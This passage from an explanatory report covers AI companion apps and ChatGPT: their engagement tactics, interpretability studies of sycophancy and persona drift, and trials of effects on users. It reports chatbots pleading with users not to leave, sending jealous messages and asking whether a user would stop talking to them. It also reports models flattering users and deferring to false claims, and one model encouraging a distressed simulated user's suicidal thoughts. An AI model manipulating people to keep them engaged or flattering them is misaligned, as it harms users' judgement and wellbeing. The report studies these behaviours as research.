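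An auditor with access to the product could settle much of this. On PolyBuzz, where 59% of replies to 200 goodbyes used a tactic, the auditor would first read the system prompt and the character descriptions, remove anything about loneliness, jealousy or keeping the user, and send the same goodbyes again. If the rate fell to 5%, the removed instructions had caused most of the tactics with that model.

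If the rate stayed near 59%, the auditor would test an earlier copy of the model, from before any training on engagement. A low rate in that copy would suggest that the reward used in engagement training caused the behavior, while a high rate would suggest that the model learned it from human text. Identical wording across many characters would instead suggest that somebody had typed in a stock reply.

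The company's records matter too, because a tactic can become part of the design without anyone having written it. A model might produce clingy goodbyes by imitating its training text, and the company might keep that version because it won an A/B test on session length. The auditor would find the test result and the decision to release, but no instruction or special reward for such goodbyes.

### Getting users to return

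Daily rewards, such as Replika's described earlier, are one way to bring users back. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Paradot also give users virtual currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky shows its daily reward on the subscription page, so anyone who collects it also sees the prices. Both apps give users the same currency for turning on notifications.

All five apps encouraged regular visits, if only through a character who expressed worry about the user's absence. Linky sent many unsolicited messages. Its users can also write to each other, so it was often hard to tell whether a notification came from a person or an AI character.

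Not everyone will call all of this manipulation. The researchers themselves disagreed about some cases, such as rewarding users with virtual currency for inviting friends, which many ordinary apps do. Their walk-throughs were short and didn't measure how the rewards affected anyone, but they show that the features exist and that new users encounter them early.

A proactive message is one that a product sends without the user having written first. Even when a model writes the message, the surrounding software controls whether it is sent. A small deployment in Japan shows how much this can matter. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes Lita, a companion the two researchers built for their employer's Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nine colleagues used it for about a month, and one of the researchers had a pilot account.

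Every three minutes, Lita's software had a language model draft a message to each user. A second model call then decided whether to send it. Its instructions were to send nothing when in doubt, and to block late-night messages without an urgent reason, messages on a theme that had just come up, and any message after three had gone unanswered.

The software evaluated 57,038 drafts and approved 441 (under 1%) as proactive messages. With looser rules, the ten users could have received many times as many messages from the same model, so the number of interruptions was almost entirely a product decision.

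Users answered 96 of the 428 proactive messages in the conversation log within an hour, or 22.4%. They answered 72.6% of the messages Lita sent in reply to something they had written. This difference is weaker evidence against proactive messages than it looks, because a person in the middle of a chat is already at the keyboard, while a person who gets an unexpected message may be in a meeting. The rate for proactive messages ranged from 2.6% to 34.7% across individual users.

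Users answered messages that drew on Lita's memory no more often than the others. They answered 22 of 123 (18%), compared with 40 of 172 (23%) that continued a recent conversation. The difference could easily be due to chance with such small numbers, but it doesn't support the idea that a reminder of something personal is especially hard to resist.

People ignored most of the messages but didn't necessarily dislike them. Six of the nine colleagues said the best thing about Lita was that it started conversations by itself. Two complained that it kept raising the same subjects, and one of them said this made replying feel like a chore. Lita had no subscription to sell, and most participants used it for less than five minutes at a time, so a commercial companion with months of intimate conversation behind it might draw people back more strongly.

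There is little evidence linking notifications to harm. The audit records that apps pay people to accept notifications, and Lita's log records how often people answered, but neither measured lost sleep, unwanted use or dependence. The interviews include one troubling case. A woman who used Character.AI was visiting her boyfriend in another city when her phone showed messages from her companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else, and claiming "I could be better". She disliked it, but a single account can't show how common such messages are or whether they change what people do.

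Companies could close this gap fairly easily. They could turn off proactive messages for a random half of willing users, leave the model and everything else unchanged, and ask both groups after a month how they had slept and whether they had used the app more than they meant to. A fall in visits alone wouldn't show that notifications had been harmful, since some users evidently like them.

### Trying to leave for good

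Ending a relationship with a companion is a larger step than ending a conversation, and some people find it hard. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. Years later, she logged in again to find old chats for the study, and the companion told her how much it had missed her. Those words came from a model. A man who wanted to quit Kindroid was instead drawn back by the avatars, because the characters' moving faces and waving hands seemed so alive.

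Rauh and colleagues met similar resistance when they told the apps they were going to unsubscribe. Most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's character wrote that it valued the friendship and pleaded with the user not to go. These were single replies, so they don't show how often each app responds this way.

Companies can also profit from conflict between users and their companions. On an app called BIMOBIMO, one participant's companion would get angry and block her, and she then had to win him back. The quarrels quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay to continue. The message limit made the quarrels profitable, whether or not anybody planned them. Suspending the limit during arguments would remove that profit without changing the model.

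Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold on tightly to their users". The accounts are better evidence that companions hold on to users than that they were designed to. A ChatGPT user had much the same experience without a companion app. When he mentioned that he was tired of studying, the chatbot replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. The levels and rewards used in companion apps played no part in this exchange. The chatbot may have taken on that role because of his own instructions or earlier messages, or because of the model's training.

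A sample of 16 people is too small to show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited on Reddit, Discord and RedNote, a Chinese social network, and approached some people who had already written publicly about their relationships. These participants may be more attached than most users, and people who drifted away from an app easily would have had little reason to volunteer. Still, six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews.

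### Reported benefits

The same accounts also include reasons people stay willingly. A young man with autism talked to a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had the same trouble with its family. He said it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Another participant felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photograph of the place. The companion recommended a nearby restaurant and later said he had eaten there on business. She knew he had made this up, but for that moment she no longer felt alone.

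De Freitas and colleagues criticize the apps' goodbyes, but they also report that their earlier research found that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Longer studies of users are needed to establish whether this relief lasts, and for whom.

In both accounts, the comfort came partly from a pretence, since the companion had no family and had never eaten in a restaurant. A rule against all human-like claims would have prevented some of the deception that worries Rauh and colleagues, but it might also have removed what these two people valued. Resistance to goodbyes is easier to give up. Flourish, also a companion, did not resist any of 200 farewells. To test whether users lose anything without clingy goodbyes, an experiment could give lonely people the same companion with and without them and measure their loneliness over several weeks.

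## What interpretability can and cannot explain

When a chatbot flatters its users or pleads with them to stay, the words come out of its model's activations. Researchers who could read those activations might hope to spot the tendency early and predict how much harm it would do. A short argument suggests that the model's internals alone won't take them that far:

1. Interpretability explains how given weights turn a given input into an output.
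2. Some causes of harm never enter that computation, and others enter only as input that the company chose.
3. Harms such as dependence and lost time depend on what a person does over weeks.
4. So the internals alone can neither reveal such harms nor show how large they are.

Even if a harm came entirely from the model's weights, someone would still have to find out what had happened to the users, so the argument doesn't depend on design being to blame. Each of its premises is open to objections, some of which are partly right.

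### Traits that carry over between conversations

The first premise is too narrow, because researchers can also look for traits that a model shows across many inputs. The activations at each layer are a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025, a team from Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which are directions in that space that represent traits such as sycophancy.

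*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to build one. Researchers start from a description of the trait in ordinary language and use it to collect some answers that show the trait and some that don't. They average the activations for each group and subtract:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

They can then monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along v, or steer it by adding a multiple of v while it answers:

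h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, and α (alpha) sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, without changing the weights.

Comparing versions of a model can also show when a trait arose. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, examined two models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a small number of simpler parts called features. Some of these features respond to signs that the text is addressed to someone, such as an instruction to reply to a user. Strengthening or weakening these features in the chatbot versions moved sycophancy in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the first model and 54 of 60 for the second. In the earlier versions, it did so in none of 32 and 4 of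 32. The features existed before the training, so the training seems to have connected them to sycophancy.

The same team then trained a model in two stages. Imitating example answers raised its score for validating people in Reddit dilemmas from 0.04 to 0.45, and further training on preferences raised it only to 0.49. This is evidence against blaming sycophancy mainly on user ratings, unless the example answers were already sycophantic. Such comparisons can trace a trait to a stage of training, but finding out why the company trained the model that way requires its records.

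Traits also appear only in certain situations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a method like persona vectors to whole characters. They had three openly available models play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared each model's activations in those roles with its activations when it responded in its ordinary, helpful manner. They used the difference to find a direction that measures how far a model has drifted from that manner.

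In simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges, the models stayed close to their usual manner when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The models in these tests had no system prompt, so this is evidence that a model can become dangerous without a companion persona.

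Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy that raises the model's activations along this direction to a set floor whenever they fall below it. On prompts designed to draw the model into a harmful role, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

But the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in an answer's position along this direction. It accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Whether the model drifts depends largely on the input, although the weights are what make drift possible.

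### What a model infers about its user

The second premise is that design often enters the computation only as input that the company chose. One objection is that a model may infer from that input that a user is easily persuaded, even if nobody wrote this in the user's profile, and treat the user differently. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings did this. Someone who read only the profile would miss the inference.

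Researchers use probes to look for a model's inferences about its user. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as the user's age, from the model's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To train the age probe, the researchers appended "I think the age of this user is" to conversations and used the activations at that point. They trained the other probes the same way. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the model had an internal representation of its user.

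In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this accuracy the text alone could explain. He trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
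| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The probes predicted a user's attribute no more accurately, within the margin of error, than predictions based on the wording alone. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained many clues to it. As Garg points out, this result doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its user. Testing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

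Other tests leave the question open too. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used conversations from human participants, and its probes beat simple guessing only in some of the later layers. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes for attributes such as race reached 100%, but they were trained on introductions that either stated the attribute or gave no information about it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tried to trace the path from a user's remark, such as one about enjoying lifting heavy weights, to the model's guess about that person. The tracing has to start from an output, and chatbots seldom state such guesses in ordinary conversations, so the researchers made the model fill in a Wikipedia-style box about the user.

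A reliable probe for "easily persuaded" users would be valuable because it might expose a model that targets a small minority of users while its average scores look fine. But the probe would first have to detect something that users' messages don't already reveal, since otherwise the company could identify the same users by reading those messages.

### Passing through the model and making the difference

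A more general objection to the second premise is that every word a chatbot produces passes through its activations, including words that result from a persona or a stored profile. Apart from causes such as a scheduler that wakes people at 2 a.m., it seems that any harmful influence must leave a trace inside the model that interpretability methods could detect.

Anything in the input that affects a chatbot's answer does so through the model's activations, but the model may not be the reason two answers differ. Suppose two people ask the same model the same question, and only the one with a stored profile gets a flattering answer. The weights are the same for both, and, apart from random word choice, the activations differ because the input does. A complete analysis of the activations would describe how the profile led to the flattery, but the two answers differ because of the profile. If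 instead two models receive the same profile and only one flatters, the difference lies in the weights.

The same distinction applies to parts of the model. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) re-examined an internal feature that tends to be active when a question names something the model doesn't know. Earlier researchers had found that strengthening this feature makes the model decline to answer. When Che and Li pushed it far above its normal values, the model declined 79% of questions, up from 33%.

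They then changed the feature at only one point in the input. An extreme value there raised the share by 12 points, but a value near the top of the normal range raised it by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Extreme values may set off processes that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Steering therefore shows that a feature can control a behaviour, but whether the model relies on it in normal use is a separate question. (The same caution applies to the features for addressing somebody, since that evidence also came largely from steering.)

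An internal change can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it. *Social Priors* (2026) describes four adapted versions of the model Qwen3-32B, all of which had moved away from the usual helpful manner along the direction Lu and colleagues identified. Limiting that movement did not change the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain. A researcher who only measured the movement might have mistaken it for the cause.

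### Tracing a seven-point rise

Suppose a stored profile raises a model's rate of unwarranted agreement from 20% to 27%, and one internal feature becomes more active when the profile is present. To find out how much of the profile's effect depends on that feature, researchers could run the same messages again with the profile, but suppress the feature to the level it had without it.

| | Feature left alone | Feature held at its level without the profile |
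|---|---|---|
| No profile | 20% | 20% |
| Profile | 27% | 23% |

The rise shrinks from 7 points to 3, so 4 points of the rise occur through that feature and the other 3 occur some other way. Statisticians call this mediation analysis.

The first row is an essential check. If the researchers had instead switched the feature off altogether, and this had lowered the rate without a profile to 16%, the profile would still have raised agreement by 7 points, to 23%. The bottom row would look the same, but the feature would affect agreement in general and account for none of the profile's effect.

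The 4 points also depend on how the researchers intervened. Che and Li recommend also running the reverse test, which copies the feature's value from the run with the profile into the run without it. In one of their tests on a Llama model, copying an internal direction's value this way reproduced 89% of the difference they wanted to explain, but removing it eliminated only 7%. Other parts of the model may compensate when one is missing, so a feature can be nearly enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it.

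Suppressing the feature would remove 4 points of agreement, and deleting the profile would remove all 7. A company that wanted to keep the profile for its useful contents might still prefer to suppress the feature, if that didn't make the model's other answers worse.

Over 1,000 messages, the feature accounts for 40 extra agreeable answers and the other routes for 30, but these counts don't show how much harm either caused. The feature's 40 answers might be about which film to watch, while the other 30 are about whether to stop taking a medicine. We also don't know whether any user believed the answers or acted on them.

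### Removing sycophancy from the weights

Jain and colleagues found that profiles raised agreement in several models but left the mechanism to future work. Researchers have more direct evidence about what happens inside a model when a user simply asserts something false. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) looked for the weights responsible in two small open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

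Researchers collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and estimated how much less likely each answer would become if a given weight were zero. They left the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions unchanged, then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated effect, about one in every ten million weights. The models gave in to users' false claims less often, including with phrasings and questions that the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights. Scores on reading, factual knowledge and coding stayed close to the original.

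But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, such as experts and reference works. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. By comparison, repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to rely on some of the same weights, but not all.

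This suggests that deferring to a user's mistake is partly a failure of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. Commercial models showed a similar pattern in their outputs. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the figures rose to 27% and 98%. A company that tried to prevent sycophancy by choosing the model that adopts fewer suggestions might also get one that ignores a correct note about a user's medication.

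Models may also adopt users' mistakes for reasons other than the wish to please that "sycophancy" implies. Commercial models adopted the user's mistake about as often when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. They gave more weight to claims from sources that the prompt described as reliable. If stored notes work the same way, this could help explain why Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy with a warning that memories may contain opinions. The finding about the weights would then suggest a remedy in the product's design.

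Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces other kinds of sycophancy, such as praising poor work or validating bad conduct. A check for deference to users on factual questions could therefore miss the flattery that matters most to someone who confides in a chatbot.

### Four weeks with a steered chatbot

The third premise is that harm depends on what people do over weeks. But those weeks consist of single messages, and researchers can study the computation behind each one. If a harmful trait is visible in the activations, researchers could find it before it does damage.

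A single chatbot answer can hurt somebody if it gives a false drug dose or encourages suicide during a crisis. For harms like these, there is no good reason to wait before acting, and a warning from the model's internals could come before anyone is hurt.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a randomized study, shows why dependence is different. The researchers trained a vector for what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They added it to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's usual behaviour) to +1 (very warm).

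About 2,000 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
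| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Steering changed only the activations, so the result is strong evidence that a model's own behaviour can affect attachment. A company could also produce some of this warmth with a system prompt. When the researchers tried prompts on two other models, the prompts controlled warmth less precisely, and a simulated user could undo much of the effect by asking for a different style. Such requests weakened the vector's effect much less, so the vector was a more reliable way to give each group a fixed level of warmth.

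However, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at +0.5 and were lower at +1. Someone who ranked the five versions by how strongly the trait was present inside the model would have wrongly expected the warmest to create the most attachment.

The effects also changed over time while the vector stayed the same. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew over time, and faster with warmer versions. The researchers describe this pattern as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and 23% of participants showed it. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

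The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did. Memory, which they also assigned at random, had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it and saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend (by 3 points). This counts against memory being the main source of attachment, at least over four weeks of short conversations.

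After the four weeks, the study found no difference in emotional or social health between people who had used warm versions and those who had used cold ones. For emotional health, the estimate was zero, with a margin of error of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People can therefore become more attached without measurable harm or benefit to their well-being. The sessions were short and the participants came from the general population, so the average might not apply to a lonely person who talks to a companion for hours every night.

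The vector probably changed more than warmth. In a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than participants experienced. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from flattery. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with a second vector added to hold sycophancy steady.

### When an internal marker could stand in for harm

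A company about to release a model would much rather measure its activations for an afternoon than follow users for months. Similarly, a drug trial may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, because earlier trials have shown that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes. An internal marker, such as the strength of a sycophancy feature, would need similar evidence that lowering it reduces harm to users.

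It would first have to add something to what the text already reveals, which the probes for user attributes failed to show. The model would also have to use the feature at its ordinary values. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) partly addresses this by selecting features that become steadily more active as answers become more sycophantic. Steering with these features made Llama 3.1 8B less sycophantic than comparable methods did. But even if a model's answers change steadily with a feature, the effects on people may not, as the peak at a moderate dose of warmth shows.

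The hardest requirement is that the marker predict how any change to the product will affect users. Suppose two updates each halve a sycophancy marker. One trains the model to correct people politely. The other deletes old memories, including those that would help the chatbot recognize that a user is heading for another crisis. If harm falls after the first update and rises after the second, the marker can't substitute for measuring harm, even if it measures sycophancy perfectly.

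Researchers would also need to renew the evidence over time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal explanations of a model's internals often no longer hold when the inputs change. A marker validated on short test questions might fail in a conversation that has lasted for months. A new model also has new weights, so researchers would have to find the marker again and check that it still predicted the same outcomes.

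None of the studies described here has linked an internal marker to lasting harm in users. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest, and it found effects on attachment but not on well-being.

A marker can still be useful as an alarm. For example, a company could have staff review conversations in which the model drifts far from its usual manner, though it should expect false alarms. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, a model was more likely to go on to answer a harmful question when its first answer was further from its usual manner, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The model moved about equally far from that manner when playing an angel or a demon, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

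### Who can look inside

Outsiders can rarely do any of this with the models behind the most popular chatbots, because reading or altering activations requires the weights, and most leading companies don't release theirs. Shapira and colleagues could test commercial models only through their answers, so they looked for the responsible weights in two much smaller models. Sun, Jun and colleagues used two model families because only those had the necessary autoencoders publicly available for both versions. Kirk and colleagues describe their model as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems. Even *The Assistant Axis*, whose authors include Anthropic staff, reports experiments on open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta.

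The results may carry over to larger models, but outsiders can't check. Even with the weights, an investigator would need the system prompt, the retrieved memories and the conversation to explain why a particular user received a particular answer, and the company or the user holds all of these.

A company has all of these, so it could run a study that outsiders can't. It could measure drift and sycophancy inside the model during an ordinary A/B test, then ask the same users three months later whether they had tried to use the chatbot less, whom they turned to for advice and how they were sleeping. If the internal measurements predicted the answers better than the transcripts alone did, the company would have early evidence of a useful marker.

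## Studies of what happens to users

An outcome study measures what happens to users, not only what the chatbot says. Outsiders can do this without access to ChatGPT's activations, for example by asking its users how they have been sleeping. Such a study can reveal a harm that nobody can yet explain. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell steeply, decades before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease.

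Randomized trials can test whether a chatbot product affects its users' well-being. If researchers assign versions of the product at random, the groups should start out about equally lonely, busy and fond of technology. If their well-being later differs by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference, whether through its model, its memory or its notifications. How precisely a trial locates the cause depends on what the researchers varied. Comparing the same chatbot with and without memory isolates the effect of memory, whereas comparing people given a chatbot with people given none measures the effect of the whole product.

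### Four weeks of voice or text

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which American adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal ones (such as how history shaped technology) or whatever they liked. All nine groups used GPT-4o.

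The two voices differed only in their custom instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the system prompt. Those instructions changed both what the chatbot said and how it sounded. The comparison between voice and text is harder to interpret because the text group got ChatGPT's default behaviour, with neither set of instructions.

Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that disrupts daily life). The table shows the estimated differences after four weeks.

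| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are tiny, but their direction is surprising, since the voice designed to be emotionally engaging left people slightly less dependent than plain text did. People also disclosed more about themselves in text. Fang and colleagues suggest that text lets users imagine whatever voice and personality suit them, and that typing is more private than speaking.

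The result for personal topics seems to conflict with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which personal conversations increased reliance compared with conversations about politics. This trial instead compared personal conversations with conversations on any subject. People who choose their own subjects may pick practical problems that they come to need a chatbot for.

The estimates in the table also adjust for how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. If a voice leads people to talk longer, and talking longer makes them lonelier, the adjusted estimates leave out that part of the harm.

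People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long they talked, so someone whose marriage was failing that month might have both talked more and felt worse.

A more serious problem is dropout. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the final analysis. The researchers excluded, among others, people who skipped three days in a row or used the wrong mode. If one version bored people, or if people who were feeling worse gave up, the remaining groups would not be comparable. To avoid this, researchers can keep sending questionnaires to everyone, including people who stop using the chatbot, and compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to. Statistical corrections can't do much when over 60% of the answers are missing.

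The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could account for both.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did include such a group. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. It also compares companions only with word games, which are another way to spend time alone with a phone. Still, it counts against the idea that companions are addictive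 for everyone who tries them.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Sycophancy can change people's judgement within minutes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers modified one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to disapprove of those actions.

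In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from Reddit, as the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
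| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about the participant's own quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The numbers are for the sycophantic version compared with the disapproving one. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to either rating, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. This suggests that neither a warning label nor a colder tone would protect users from flattery.

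The effect on willingness to repair was about a third to a half as large in the live chat as in the imagined quarrels, probably because people already had firm views about their own lives. The experiments did not measure whether the effect of one conversation fades by the next morning or builds up over months of similar conversations. They did measure some behaviour as well as ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic one.

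The study had no neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

In the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. The paper's title refers to dependence, but these effects are weaker. Dependence would mean that people returned when they'd rather not, or couldn't manage without the chatbot.

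These experiments test the effects of flattery rather than of any design feature that might cause it. The evidence of harm holds whether the flattery came from instructions, memory or training, but a company can't learn from it what to change.

### Withholding one feature

To find out what to change, a company could leave memory switched off for a random 1% of new users. Six months later, it could ask them and a sample of everyone else the same questions about sleep, friends and unwanted use. This test, which engineers call a holdout, isolates the effect of one feature in the real product, with the model's weights unchanged, over a period long enough for dependence to develop. New users are better for this than existing ones, who might be upset simply by losing a familiar feature.

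The company experiments described earlier came close to this. Chai switched its scorer on and off, and Meta varied its reward for hearts. But the companies measured only conversations, return visits and reactions, so the experiments could not detect harms that those measures don't capture.

A holdout is also easier to defend ethically than most trials of suspected harms. Researchers can't give people a feature to find out whether it makes them suicidal, but they can remove it for some users and see whether fewer of them have crises. This assumes that the feature isn't protecting anyone. Memory might protect some users, so a company running this trial should monitor crises in both groups and stop early if the group without memory does worse.

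The rarest harms require very large groups. Suppose 0.10% of users suffer a serious crisis within six months without the feature, and 0.15% do with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Putting in the numbers gives:

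n = 7.84 × 0.0025 / 0.0005² ≈ 78,000

We would then expect about 78 crises in one group and 117 in the other. The result depends heavily on how common the harm is and how much it rises:

| Rate without the feature | Rate with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.20% | 23,500 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |

A university can study the harm in the last row, which might be losing sleep to a chatbot several nights a week, but usually not the one in the first row. Fang and colleagues paid each participant $100 for completing the study. Paying two groups of 78,000 at that rate would cost about $16 million, and with the same dropout rate as in their trial, researchers would have to enrol about 200,000 people per group. A company with 100 million users could fill both groups with less than half a percent of its users. For that company, a rise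 of 0.05 percentage points would mean 50,000 more people in crisis.

Outside researchers could limit a trial to people at high risk, such as those with a recent depressive episode, which might move the problem from the first row to the third. But the result might not apply to anyone else, and the trial would need close clinical supervision.

Even a huge company could be misled by counting the messages it already has that mention suicide. If a chatbot's memory feature makes people confide more, such messages could become more common while the number of suicidal users stays the same. Questionnaires avoid this problem, but many users ignore them, and the people in the worst state may be the least likely to answer.

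### When a company takes something away

Companies sometimes change a product for everyone at once. If the timing had nothing to do with how users were feeling, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment, meaning a comparison they didn't arrange.

The best-known case is Replika. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for all users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses this removal to study how people react when a companion's character suddenly changes. On Replika's Reddit forum, which had about 60,000 members, the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Users described their companions as "lobotomized", and some reported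 suicidal thoughts.

A regulator prompted the change, so a rise in unhappiness among users is unlikely to have caused it. The size of the rise is less certain. The percentages count posts, not people, and distressed users may have written several each while contented ones had no reason to write. Luka also tightened its age checks at the same time. We don't learn how Luka removed the role-play. It could have used a filter, new instructions or a retrained model, but the users' distress would have been just as real with any of these methods.

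But this distress came from losing the feature, and it doesn't show that having the feature was harmful. Critics of companion apps can cite it as proof of dependence, and admirers as proof of how much the companions meant to users. People also grieve when they lose a dog, and we don't conclude that the dog was bad for them. To learn whether the role-play had been harmful, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or so and see whether they were better or worse off than before the change.

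On 24 March, Luka then let users who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companions. This made a cleaner comparison possible, because people who joined in the last days of January probably differ very little from people who joined in the first days of February, but only the January group got the choice. Luka could have compared the two groups using sign-up dates and a questionnaire. The result would apply only to new users, who had had little time to become attached.

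The retirement of GPT-4o is a natural experiment in changing the model rather than a product feature. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, while the app stayed largely the same. After protests it restored GPT-4o for paying users for a time, then ended developers' access in February 2026, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. Users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who describes crying all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart".

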